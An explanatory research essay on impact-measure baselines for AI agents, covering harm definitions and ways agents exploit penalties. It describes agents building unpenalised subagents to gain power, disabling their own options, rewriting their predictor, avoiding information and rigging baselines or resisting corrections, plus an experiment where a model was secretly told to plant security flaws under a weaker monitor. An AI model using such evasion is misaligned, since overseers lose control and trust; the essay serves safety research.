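The preemption problem remains. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob ends up no worse off than he would have been otherwise, so under the comparative account Alice hasn't harmed him. Richens and colleagues respond by measuring only the direct effect of Alice's action. They hold Eve's behaviour fixed as it actually was, so in the comparison world neither Alice nor Eve steals the clubs. Bob keeps them in that world, so Alice's theft counts as harm.

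Direct harm isn't always the right measure, though. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which happens to stop Eve from stealing $2. Most people would say Alice harmed Bob. Now suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't rescue him, shoots him to spare him the pain. Many people would say she didn't harm him, or at least not in the sense that matters. The two cases have the same causal structure. Richens and colleagues conclude that direct harm and total harm are different quantities, and that anyone asking about harm has to say which they mean.

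Measuring direct harm would penalize the robot for killing the fish before the drum burst, and for taking a job that another robot would otherwise have done. This measure doesn't help when two robots pour at once, because neither affects what the other does. There is no indirect effect to remove, so each robot's direct harm is still zero.

### Harm as causation

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) abandon the simple comparison. One of their examples is a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before a rebel group would have killed everyone there. They hold that the drone harmed the refugees even though they would have died anyway.

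Under their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The person ends up worse off than a default level of well-being.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The definition of causation lets us hold some actual facts fixed while changing the action. In an example from the philosophy literature, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. He was already dead, so the cannonball didn't kill him. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

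The same reasoning applies to the robot and the drum. It also covers joint causes, because a set of actions can be a cause. When two robots each pour ten litres, the two actions together cause the fish's death, and each action is part of that cause. When twenty robots pour a litre each, any eleven of those actions form a cause, because without them only nine litres would have gone in, which is too little to kill the fish.

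| | Inaction baseline | Direct harm | Harm as causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drum about to burst | no impact | harm | harm |
| Second robot pours too | no impact | no harm | harm by the two together |
| A hundred robots available | no impact | harm | harm |

This approach also makes the verdict less sensitive to what the robot learns. Under an inaction baseline, the robot's penalty shrinks as it becomes more certain that the drum will burst. Whether the robot caused the deaths doesn't depend on that probability, so finding out about the drum wouldn't excuse the robot. It would still need a good world model to know that its fluid killed the fish.

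Beckers and colleagues add a stricter kind of harm for cases where the alternative would have been worse. A self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. If its only other option was to hit the stationary car, it harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him. Bob says the self-driving car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. If he is right, and alerting him counts as an option, then the car did strictly harm him. The definition doesn't settle this dispute, but it shows that the two sides disagree about which options to compare.

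Richens and colleagues object that the causal definition classifies some harmless choices as harmful. A soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we imagine a rescue but hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, the soldier lives. The officer's inaction therefore counts as harm, even though he couldn't have saved the soldier. An impact penalty based on this definition could punish an agent for doing nothing about a disaster it couldn't have prevented.

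Their other objection, a practical one, is that an agent applying the causal definition may have to check every alternative action against every set of facts it could hold fixed, and the number of sets doubles with each new variable. Beckers and colleagues expect the relevant models to be small, but a robot's learned model of a building is unlikely to be small.

Beckers and colleagues object that the formula can also miss harm. If harm means doing worse than a default action, the default action can never be harmful. A doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a drug that causes a rare, severe reaction has plainly harmed the patient, but if following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that the drug should be compared with no treatment in this case. Beckers and colleagues also want a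 principled rule for deciding which indirect effects to leave out, but nobody has supplied one.

A causal model alone may not settle such cases. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) discusses a case that has the same causal structure as a backup-cause case, but in which people judge the cause differently. According to the paper, this is because people also consider which alternatives would have been normal. An agent can't infer what would have been normal from a prediction of what inaction leads to.

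### Less harm at every step, more harm overall

A more recent argument is directed at counterfactual harm in general. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) described three hypothetical options for treating tuberculosis and ranked the possible results from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | death (1), 1/6 of patients | latent infection (4), 5/6 |
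| Strong antibiotics | extensive drug resistance (2), 1/2 | cure with side effects (5), 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | some drug resistance (3), 5/6 | cure without side effects (6), 1/6 |

Switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics leaves between a third and a half of patients worse off. The exact share depends on which patients get which results, which no trial can reveal because each patient gets only one treatment. Switching from strong to weak antibiotics also harms between a third and a half. Each switch is therefore acceptable in that it helps at least as many people as it harms, but together they leave between two thirds and five sixths of patients worse off than they would be with no treatment.

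Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average well-being. Once someone has assigned a value to each result, this method can't rank option A above B, B above C, and C above A. But the ranking depends heavily on the values chosen. In their own example, strong antibiotics rank first under one reasonable set of values and last under another.

The argument applies more strongly to some designs than others. The ranking becomes circular because the comparisons count how many patients are worse off, not by how much, and because each new treatment becomes the default for the next comparison. With the formula from Richens and colleagues and a fixed default, each option gets a single score, so the ranking can't be circular. It may still be circular if the agent's baseline changes with its own past choices. Comparing averages also doesn't solve the problem of inevitable harm, because the average is the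 same whether the robot or the drum kills the fish.

Researchers are starting to train agents with counterfactual penalties. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) subtract a penalty proportional to the share of people who would have done better under a reference action. In their example with four patients, always choosing surgery gives the best total outcome, 30, but harms patients half the time. Using surgery only at the first of two stages lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

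To estimate the harm rate, Li and colleagues need to know how strongly people's results under one action correlate with their results under the other, and the data can't show this. Suppose an action improves results by one unit on average, and results vary with a standard deviation of one unit under either action. By their formula for normally distributed results, the action harms about 1% of people if the correlation is 0.9, 24% if it is zero and 30% if it is −0.9. They recommend trying a range of correlations to see whether the conclusions change.

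The same gap makes it hard to check an agent from outside. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI that correctly predicts the results of its decisions. They show that an observer who sees only those decisions and their results can narrow down how much harm the AI believes a decision does, relative to a default, but generally can't work out the exact figure. For example, 20% of patients die with either of the two treatments for the deadly disease. Any patients harmed must be among them, but an observer couldn't tell how many of them the AI believed would have died anyway, so its estimate of the share harmed could be anything from 0 to 20%.

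### Killing and letting die

Adam Shimi, a reader, raised the example of the car and the pedestrian with Krakovna in 2020. After Krakovna explained that the baseline describes what happens by default, Shimi asked whether impact measures could distinguish between different kinds of default. Shimi felt that killing someone by failing to act was different from failing to act when nobody dies as a result.

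Krakovna replied that impact measures don't make this kind of judgement. Doing nothing is like never being deployed, and if someone dies while an agent is undeployed, the death isn't the agent's responsibility or part of its impact. Krakovna suspected that the intuition came partly from the word "killing", which implies responsibility, and asked whether Shimi would still have the question if it were phrased as someone dying while the agent does nothing. Shimi then suggested comparing both outcomes with the current state, since a death is a bigger change than braking, but conceded that this was less clear in cases like the open door.

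Krakovna's position has a practical advantage, because an agent penalized for every death it failed to prevent would have a reason to intervene everywhere, and its designers would have to specify its duties before they could compute any penalty. But with the stepwise baseline, the comparison with an undeployed agent doesn't fit a car that the agent has already set in motion.

A stepwise baseline doesn't penalize an agent for failing to do something people rely on it to do. If a care robot gives a patient insulin every morning and one morning does nothing, its penalty is zero. Beckers and colleagues could count the missed dose as harm by setting the default level of well-being to that of a patient who has had their insulin. They similarly suggest that withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one. Richens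 and colleagues distinguish a doctor who fails to give a standard treatment from a passer-by with no duty to help. A better world model wouldn't settle who has that duty, because a second robot that happened to be in the patient's room could have exactly the same model as the care robot.

In the same discussion, Turner also suggested training a simpler policy and using it in place of the no-op, so that the baseline reflects what normally happens. A simple policy for the care robot would presumably give the insulin, so skipping it would incur a penalty. But if the robot's normal routine included emptying its tank into the pond, the baseline would include that too.

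## How an agent can influence its own baseline

If a care robot's baseline reflects its normal routine, the robot can change the baseline by changing the routine. Agents can influence other impact penalties in similar ways. Attainable utility and relative reachability depend on what the agent could do next, and every inaction baseline depends on what the agent predicts. The agent can therefore lower its penalty by changing its own options or beliefs, without acting any more carefully.

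### A helper that does the work

The stepwise-inaction penalty is zero whenever the agent takes the no-op. In 2020 Armstrong worked out how an agent could exploit this by building a subagent to act for it. In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, a robot in a long corridor earns a reward once any robot stands on a blue button at the far end. The corridor has teleporters along one wall, and a robot that reaches one can go anywhere from then on. Reaching a teleporter represents becoming very powerful, which the designers want to prevent, so they add an auxiliary goal of standing on a red button that can be reached only by teleporting.

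Suppose this goal is worth 0.9ⁿ to a robot that is n moves from a teleporter. The robot starts two moves away, where the goal is worth 0.81. A step closer raises the value to 0.9 and incurs a penalty of 0.09, while a step back lowers it to 0.729 and incurs a penalty of 0.081. If the penalty weight is high enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter.

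If spare parts are nearby, the robot has a better plan. It assembles a helper while staying two moves from the teleporter, so its penalty is zero. It then does nothing, which keeps the penalty at zero, while the helper walks to the teleporter and jumps to the blue button.

The helper mustn't change how well the robot could pursue its auxiliary goal, the red button. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a suitable program. If the robot ever pursues the auxiliary goal, the helper helps or hinders it just enough to keep the goal's value the same. Otherwise, the helper does whatever the robot built it to do, and since the robot never pursues the auxiliary goal, this is what always happens.

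Measures that don't refer to the agent's abilities, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of questions about the world, have the same weakness under this baseline. They might penalize the robot for assembling the helper, but not for anything the helper does later.

### Do rollouts solve the problem?

Krakovna replied to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that this is a problem of delayed effects, which inaction rollouts are meant to capture. The rollout after the helper's creation includes what the helper does next. The robot therefore escapes a penalty only if the helper achieves none of the auxiliary goals, and designers can choose goals that it is bound to achieve. One such goal is to reach any state other than the one before the helper existed. If nothing else changes the world, this goal is reached only if the robot creates the helper, so creating it incurs a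 penalty.

Armstrong objected that this would require a general way to identify subagents, which may be impossible. Krakovna answered that the designers only need to recognise the starting state. Armstrong's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a penalty for building the helper only works if it is larger than the penalty for doing the job safely. Designers will set the penalty weight low enough for the robot to do something useful, and building a helper may be the way to do it with the smallest penalty. If a delivery takes 20 steps with a penalty of 0.05 each, the total penalty is 1, so the robot would do better to build a helper for a penalty of 0.3.

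Krakovna identified one reason why building a helper might incur such a small penalty. Once the agent has built the helper and gone idle, the stepwise baseline works like an initial-inaction baseline that starts when the helper is created. If the agent driving on the winding road built an autopilot at the first bend, it would lose about 11 points once instead of 1,100 over the whole trip.

Rollouts still limit what the helper can do. They predict a future in which the agent does nothing, and the agent really does nothing, so the helper can't behave well in the prediction and badly in reality. In the teleporter example, the helper can't press the red button, but it can still gain the ability to teleport. The limit now applies to the helper's actions instead of the agent's abilities.

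Even this limit disappears if the rollouts follow a different policy from the one-step comparison. Suppose designers want to avoid predicting a crash at every bend, so they let the rollouts follow the road but still compare each action with a no-op. The agent can program its helper to behave perfectly as long as the agent follows the road, and to do anything at all once the agent stops. If the agent then does nothing forever, the penalty is still calculated from futures in which it follows the road, and those futures never happen.

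### Which measures hold up

The initial-inaction baseline doesn't change when the agent goes idle, so the agent can't escape the penalty just by stopping. Armstrong found that the outcome then depends on what the deviation measure counts.

| What the measure counts | Stepwise inaction, no rollouts | Initial inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, such as the billions of questions | helper escapes | penalty holds |
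| Losses in what the agent can do, as in relative reachability | helper escapes | penalty holds |
| Gains in what the agent can do | helper escapes | helper mostly escapes |

Suppose an agent that has done nothing could earn 40 points on an auxiliary goal. It then builds a helper that could earn 90 points on that goal but doesn't take orders. By itself, the agent can still earn only 40, so a measure of the agent's gains gives zero, although the two machines together could earn 90.

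The agent can't hide a loss in the same way. If it gives its own legs to the helper and can then earn only 10 points, a measure of losses gives a penalty of 30. The agent could avoid this penalty by keeping the helper obedient, but then the two together would still have the ability that the measure protects.

Attainable utility preservation penalises both gains and losses in power, so the helper mostly defeats its limit on gains. Armstrong considers this worse for attainable utility preservation than for relative reachability, because the former was meant to limit the agent's power. But relative reachability remained effective partly because it never penalised gains in power, which is also why it didn't protect the off switch in the earlier tests.

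*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the Q-values in attainable utility with arbitrary scoring functions, so designers could score the world instead of the agent's abilities. Judging by the table, this would help only if they also stopped restarting the comparison at every step.

In the most extreme version of Armstrong's example, the helper keeps the agent in a box and promises to obey certain orders that the agent will never give. The agent's measured abilities stay the same, and the helper is effectively the same agent with a weaker penalty. In a comment on the teleporter example, Turner called the gap between measured and actual power the main open problem in impact measurement.

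### Giving up options

An agent can also exploit a penalty on its own abilities without a helper, by making itself unable to do something. Armstrong's *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* gives an example in a gridworld where the robot's task is to press a blue button and its auxiliary goal is to press a red one.

The robot starts eight moves from the blue button and seven from the red one. The short route to the blue button passes within three moves of the red one and ends seven moves away from it. A long route of 46 moves never gets closer to the red button than seven moves, but at one point is 30 moves away. Armstrong leaves the rewards as symbols. Suppose the blue button is worth 90 points, the red one is worth 50, and each turn of delay multiplies a reward by 0.8. With the stepwise baseline, moving from n to m moves away from the red button then incurs a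 total penalty of

50 · |0.8ⁿ − 0.8ᵐ|

The robot can also block its own ability to move south for 31 turns, without losing any time. The red button is to the south, so the quickest way to reach it would then be to wait three steps north of it until the block ends, which would take 34 turns in total instead of seven. The robot incurs a single penalty of 50 · (0.8⁷ − 0.8³⁴), or about 10.5, for this change. Walking to the blue button no longer affects how soon it could reach the red one, so the short route adds nothing to the penalty.

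| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 15.1 | 30.2 | −15.1 |
| Long route | 0.0 | 20.8 | −20.8 |
| Block southward moves, then short route | 15.1 | 10.5 | **4.6** |

Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its choices later. This robot would give up up to 4.6 points to block its own move south. It wouldn't have moved south anyway, so it isn't restricting itself to avoid temptation, as people sometimes do. It blocks the move because the penalty depends on what it could do if it pursued the red button. The robot then can't move south if somebody later needs it out of the way.

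The size of the gain depends on parameters such as the discount factor. Above about 0.91, the robot loses more from this particular block than from the short route's own penalty, because a higher discount factor increases the loss from delayed access to the red button. Other restrictions could lead to a smaller loss. With the starting-state or initial-inaction baseline, the comparison robot always remains seven moves from the red button, so a restriction that kept the real robot exactly seven turns away would eliminate the penalty.

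Turner agreed that the other baselines could cause the same behaviour, and thought that solving this problem without bringing back interference or offsetting would solve much of the subagent problem. Turner also saw a possible benefit, which was that if finishing a task would make an agent more powerful in general, the agent might restrict itself to gaining only the narrow ability it needed.

Rohin Shah asked why the inconsistency arises, since an agent whose reward depends only on the state of the world is normally time-consistent. Shah answered that Armstrong's example leaves the block out of the state, even though the block affects the penalty. Designers could instead record in the state whether the robot can move south. The robot would then be time-consistent in the technical sense, but it would still have a reason to block the move. Its reward would also depend on whether it had restricted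 itself, which designers presumably don't want.

### Rewriting the predictor

These examples assume the agent knows what it can do. A comment on *Subagents and impact measures: summary tables* points out that an agent with a partial view of the world would be limiting changes in its beliefs about what it can reach. The penalty then also depends on whatever produces those beliefs.

Armstrong and Levinstein raise this problem at the end of their paper. Their AI calculates its penalty using its own probability estimator, P′, and they ask what would happen if it modified P′. In the wall example, the agent at first scored −0.4 for knocking the wall down. If it could install a predictor that gives every event the same probability whatever the agent does, all its penalties would be zero, and knocking the wall down would score 0.5.

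Whether the agent installs the new predictor depends on which predictor it uses to evaluate the plan. With the current predictor, installing the new one and then knocking down the wall still scores −0.4. If the agent uses whichever predictor will be in place when it reaches the wall, the same plan scores 0.5.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent won't modify its utility function if it judges the change by its current one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. They describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses the bug to replace its goal with one that is always fully satisfied. But they assume that self-modification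 doesn't affect the agent's beliefs about its environment. Their result therefore protects the predictor only if designers include the penalty, as the current predictor calculates it, in the utility function.

Armstrong and Levinstein consider a similar reassurance, that an AI committed to low impact would ensure its future versions were too. They don't find it fully convincing. The subagent examples show one reason for doubt, since a penalty that measures only the agent's own abilities gives it no incentive to build careful successors. Armstrong and Levinstein also worry about careless definitions of P′. If the code defines P′ as the output of a particular box, the AI can alter the box. It might also alter how other software prepares the inputs to P′.

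Ordinary training can change the predictor too. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of an agent that is 90% sure the world is in the first of two states. One model might represent this belief as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward calculated from these numbers would encourage the opposite behaviour after the update, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresees this may try to preserve its current model. If it has an impact penalty, it could therefore resist corrections to a mistaken baseline.

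The paper's alternative is an agent that plans as if its current model will choose all its future actions. When training supplies a new model, the agent uses it, but it never plans for the change, so it has no reason to prevent or cause it. However, the agent may abandon its plans whenever the model changes. It also still chooses what to observe, and that choice can affect its penalty even if it never interferes with the predictor.

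### Information worth seeking or avoiding

Suppose the agent at the wall thinks the crew will come with probability 0.4, and it could find out for certain by reading a work order in a nearby office. As before, knocking the wall down saves time worth 0.5. With an updated baseline, the penalty for doing so is 1 minus the probability that the crew will come.

| | Without reading | Order says the crew is coming (40%) | Order says it isn't (60%) |
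|---|---|---|---|
| Knock down the wall | −0.1 | **0.5** | −0.5 |
| Go around | **0** | 0 | **0** |

If the agent doesn't read the order, it goes around and scores 0. If it does, its expected score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it would give up to 0.2 to read it. The order is valuable only because it might excuse the demolition, since it doesn't make either route faster. It would have no value if the penalty were based on a frozen model.

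An agent can also gain by staying ignorant. Suppose a robot earns 0.4 for pulling a lever that opens a closed valve and closes an open one. Its penalty is the amount by which pulling the lever changes the predicted probability that the valve ends up open. If the robot thinks each position is equally likely, that probability is 0.5 whether or not it pulls the lever, so pulling it incurs no penalty and scores 0.4. If the robot looks at the valve first, pulling the lever changes the probability by 1 and scores −0.6, so the robot does nothing and scores 0. The robot would therefore give up as much as 0.4 to avoid looking, even though pulling the lever reverses the valve either way.

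Both agents learn honestly. An honest learner's current estimate equals the average of the estimates it might have after learning more. Learning therefore can't reduce the expected penalty for a fixed action, but it can increase that penalty, as with the valve. The agent at the wall gains only because it can choose its action after reading the order.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues use a version of this property to separate honest from steered learning in agents that learn their goals while pursuing them. In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker, which would earn 10 points, or a doctor, which would earn 1. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals the same fact. But if the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, it can choose its goal by choosing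 whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change what it expects to learn.

An agent can sometimes rig its baseline too. Suppose designers tell the agent to take the crew's plans from whichever schedule it reads first. The agent knows that the old schedule lists the wall for demolition and the new one doesn't. It reads the old one first, sets the baseline probability of demolition to 1, and knocks down the wall for a score of 0.5. An honest learner wouldn't change its estimate after reading either schedule, because it already knew what both contained.

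A riggable learning process can also make an agent refuse to learn. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' gridworld experiments, both parents were certain to say doctor, but the learning rule gave the two careers equal weight until the agent asked them. The agent never asked and went straight for the banker's money, scoring 4.9 by its own count but −0.1 by the correct goal.

The learned baseline in Krakovna and colleagues' sushi experiment could have the same effect, because the dish in that baseline stayed put until the agent had tried standing still. Their agent didn't plan around its own learning. An agent that did, and suspected that the belt would move, would have a reason never to stand still beside the belt, so that it could keep earning a bonus for saving the real dish.

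Keeping the expected result the same isn't always enough to stop an agent from manipulating its reward. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that is about to learn from a coin toss which side it will play. It earns a reward if its own side wins, but before the toss it can switch the reward to the other side. White and black remain equally likely to be the rewarded side, so the process isn't riggable. The agent still makes the switch, because it can then earn the reward by losing on purpose, which is easier than winning.

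They therefore define a stronger condition. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the goal and the agent only discovers them. An initial-inaction baseline can meet this condition, because what would have happened without the agent's actions doesn't depend on those actions. A stepwise baseline can't meet it, because it starts from a state the agent helped to create. If the agent phones the crew to book the demolition, the baseline at the next step includes a demolished wall. With rollouts, the agent still incurs a penalty of 0.6 for the call, the same as if it had knocked down the wall itself.

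Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, an agent could pursue the goal that somebody would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on, rather than the goal they will actually write in an hour. It then gains nothing by writing the message itself. But this goal depends on a prediction about a world without the agent, so it has the same weakness as an inaction baseline if the agent can alter its predictor. They also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. An agent may therefore have a reason to influence its designers' corrections if they keep the ability to correct its baseline.

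## Fixing the baseline from outside the agent's model

An agent has less room to influence its baseline if the designers choose the default before it starts work. Proposals for doing this range from a hand-written driving rule to an insurance contract. They replace the no-op with a chosen default d, so the penalty in the wall example becomes

β · |pₙ(a) − pₙ(d)|

The designers fix d, and n still counts the revisions of the agent's world model. But each revision can change what the agent expects to follow from d.

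### Staying in lane

On the winding road, where a no-op leads to a crash at every bend, an obvious default is for the car to stay in its lane. This solves the problem with the coffee as long as the road is clear. The coffee stays in the cup in the baseline, so a careful driver gets no penalty and a driver that spills it gets a penalty of 1.

Suppose the car then learns that a tree has fallen across its lane. Staying in lane would now end in a crash, so steering around the tree incurs a penalty of 11 with the coffee in the cup and 10 without it. Learning about the tree has brought back the old fault, even though the default is still the same.

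The designers could write a more careful rule, such as staying in lane and braking for obstacles, but the default action would then depend on what the car perceives. If the car mistakes shadows for fallen trees, it brakes for them in the baseline, and once it can tell the difference, it drives on. An unconditional rule, such as holding the wheel straight, doesn't change as the car's perception improves, but it is much less safe. Making a default safer therefore tends to make it rely more on the agent's model.

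### A simpler policy

In a comment under Vika's 2020 post, Turner suggested using a simpler trained policy as the default, which would spare designers from writing such a rule. Turner thought attainable utility preservation could be seen as improving on this policy. The agent would depart from it only where the gain in reward outweighed the penalty.

If the simple policy has learned to walk around walls, the scores in the demolition example stay the same, because going around the wall leaves it to the crew, just as standing still does. Knocking the wall down still scores −0.4 before the agent reads the work order and 0.4 afterwards. Freezing the simple policy wouldn't prevent this change, because it comes from what the agent has learned about the crew.

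The simple policy may also act poorly in states that a more capable agent has reached, because it may never have encountered such states in training. The stepwise comparison depends on what the policy would do there. If the agent has taken a lift apart to repair it, a policy trained to walk along corridors might do something senseless next, and the baseline would include the result.

Developers of language models already use a simpler policy as a reference point. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025) says that they train all cutting-edge models with rewards and a penalty for moving away from a "base policy" that only predicts. The penalty is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. If the trained model always takes an action to which the base policy gives probability q, the penalty is ln(1/q).

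This penalty doesn't require predicting the action's effects, so learning about a demolition crew wouldn't change it. But it depends on how well the base policy imitates a trustworthy person. For example, if the base policy exactly matched that of an engineer who would never delete the company's backups, q would be 0 and the penalty for deleting them would be infinite.

A model based on 1,000 of the engineer's decisions is less certain. Laplace's rule, a standard estimate of the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, gives q = 1/1,002 and a penalty of 6.9. After a million decisions the penalty is 13.8, so a thousand times as much data only doubles it, and a large enough reward would outweigh either figure. The paper finds more generally that this kind of penalty stops being reliable for controlling an advanced agent when the base policy is a Bayesian predictive model of a trusted policy.

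### What people expected

Rohin Shah suggested comparing the agent's behaviour with what people expected it to do. In his example of ordinary traffic, a stepwise-inaction baseline compares every other driver with one who has suddenly fallen unconscious, so they all have a huge impact on you by continuing to drive. If the baseline is what you expected, normal driving has almost no impact, and a driver who fell unconscious would have a large one.

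Krakovna replied that you could instead compare each driver with one who had never left the garage. Shah objected that the roads in that baseline are always empty, so drivers would constantly feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 miles an hour. It is also unclear when a person's inaction should begin, while a simulated agent has an obvious starting point.

Krakovna's main reply was that Shah's baseline is a counterfactual too, because somebody has to model what would have happened if the world had gone as expected. It also requires a lot of information from people, who may not have one clear expectation. For example, someone can be surprised by a friend's behaviour and still feel they should have seen it coming. Shah agreed that there was no clear way to code such a baseline, and had offered it as an account of what feels impactful to people, without a strong view on whether it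 would prevent catastrophes.

There is a further ambiguity, because people can expect an action or an outcome. Suppose the owner of the wall expects the robot to go around it and thinks there is a 10% chance that a crew will come. The robot has read the work order and puts the chance at 90%. With the rewards from the earlier example, the choice of predictions decides what the robot does:

| Predictions used in the penalty | Knock down the wall | Go around | Stop the crew |
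|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's prediction for both the expected action and the real one | **0.4** | 0 | −1.05 |
| Owner's expected outcome, robot's prediction for the real action | −0.4 | −0.8 | **−0.25** |
| Owner's prediction for both | −0.4 | **0** | −0.25 |

If the designers fix only the expected action, the robot demolishes the wall, as it would with an updated inaction baseline. If they fix the expected outcome, the robot stops a crew that the owner hadn't heard about, as it would with a frozen baseline.

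People's expectations also change. If a delivery robot crushes the same flower bed every week, the neighbour comes to expect it, and the damage stops counting as impact. Shah pointed out an extreme case of a similar idea: nothing could be impactful to people who knew exactly what was going to happen.

### Leaving the decision to a person

The last row of the table is close to what Kosoy calls the Hippocratic principle. Under this principle, an AI should not make things worse, judged by the user's own beliefs, than they would be if the user handled them alone. Kosoy argues that somebody who already has such an AI can either run it or keep thinking about other designs, and that the principle makes running it at least as good by that person's beliefs.

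The agent's learning can't change this comparison, because both sides of it use the user's beliefs. The robot would go around the wall both before and after reading the work order. Like freezing the whole model that the penalty uses, this comparison leaves out any danger that only the agent has discovered, at least until the agent tells the user about it.

Marklund and colleagues also keep the agent's beliefs out of their baseline, which reflects the designer's uncertainty instead. The designer's estimate can still change as the designer learns, but what the agent learns doesn't directly affect it. Keeping the agent's beliefs out is easier here than in an impact penalty, because the agent never has to compute the baseline.

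In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the agent sometimes lets a human advisor choose an action and learns from the advisor's choices which actions are safe. Kosoy proves a limit on the agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best possible behaviour. Earlier proofs of this kind usually assumed either that the agent could start again after each attempt or that there were no traps (mistakes it could never recover from). Kosoy assumes neither, but the proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses about the world.

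When the agent hands a decision to its advisor, it can observe what follows from the default instead of predicting it. The proof assumes that the advisor avoids catastrophic actions and sometimes takes the best one. One reader doubted that an advisor could do this without understanding the AI's world model, since the advisor may need that model to tell which actions are catastrophic. Kosoy has explored judging safety by the advisor's beliefs instead of by the real environment. The agent then does as well as possible according to those beliefs, but may do worse in reality.

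Delegation loses much of its value if the agent only imagines delegating. Suppose a robot's default is to ask the owner before touching a wall, and no crew is coming. Knocking the wall down is worth 0.5, asking loses 0.1, and the robot does whatever the owner says. With β = 1, the penalty is the difference between the probability that the wall ends up gone and the probability that it would be gone if the robot asked.

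| Predicted chance that the owner agrees | Knock down without asking | Ask first | Go around without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | **0.15** | −0.5 |
| 95% | **0.45** | 0.375 | −0.95 |

Once the robot is more than 80% sure that the owner would agree, it stops asking. Getting to know the owner better therefore makes the robot less likely to ask. It would also sometimes knock down a wall whose owner would have refused. Designers can avoid this by counting only permission actually given.

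### Calibrating the penalty

A different approach is to accept that the comparison will move and keep adjusting the penalty weight to compensate. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by Overman and Bayati, does this with a version of attainable utility preservation. The designers choose a baseline action a₀ for each state, such as doing nothing, deferring to a person or taking whichever action does least harm by some known measure. Several overseers, which may be small language models, then score the options, and the agent takes the action that maximises

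U(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here U is the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is, and qᵢ is the score from overseer i. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no harm, and updates the weight:

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

The designers choose α, the rate of harm they will tolerate, and η, the size of each adjustment. Harm raises λ and makes the agent more cautious, while a run of harmless actions lowers it.

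Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the average loss. Adding up all the updates shows that the average exceeds α only to the extent that λ has risen since the start. But λ can't rise forever. Above some threshold λ̄ the agent always takes the baseline action, which they assume causes no harm, so λ starts to fall. With λ₀ as the starting weight, the average loss over the first T actions is therefore at most

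α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

Suppose α is 5%, η is 0.3, λ starts at 0 and the threshold is 3. The limit is then 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000, even if an adversary chooses the situations. If reports of harm arrive up to D actions late, the limit rises by D/T, which shrinks as the number of actions, T, grows. But if the reports are consistently biased, the error may never go away.

The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten runs of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project. The baseline action was to accept the lowest-effort patch, which never had a planted flaw.

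| Setting | Accepted patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least-effort patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flaws stayed close to or below the target, and the system solved more problems than the baseline did. The gain is harder to judge because the comparison doesn't include how many problems a rule of always accepting the medium-effort patch would have solved. That patch never had a planted flaw either, so the rule would also have had a flaw rate of zero.

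The researchers also tried four ways of choosing the baseline patch, with a target rate of 10%. Always using the least-effort patch gave a rate of 10.4%. The other three methods chose the baseline using the overseers' scores and gave rates between 9.8% and 11.1%. These results are reassuring about the guarantee but give little evidence about which baseline is best, because the system adjusts λ until the rate is near the target in every case. With the three score-based methods, better overseers could also change which patch serves as the baseline.

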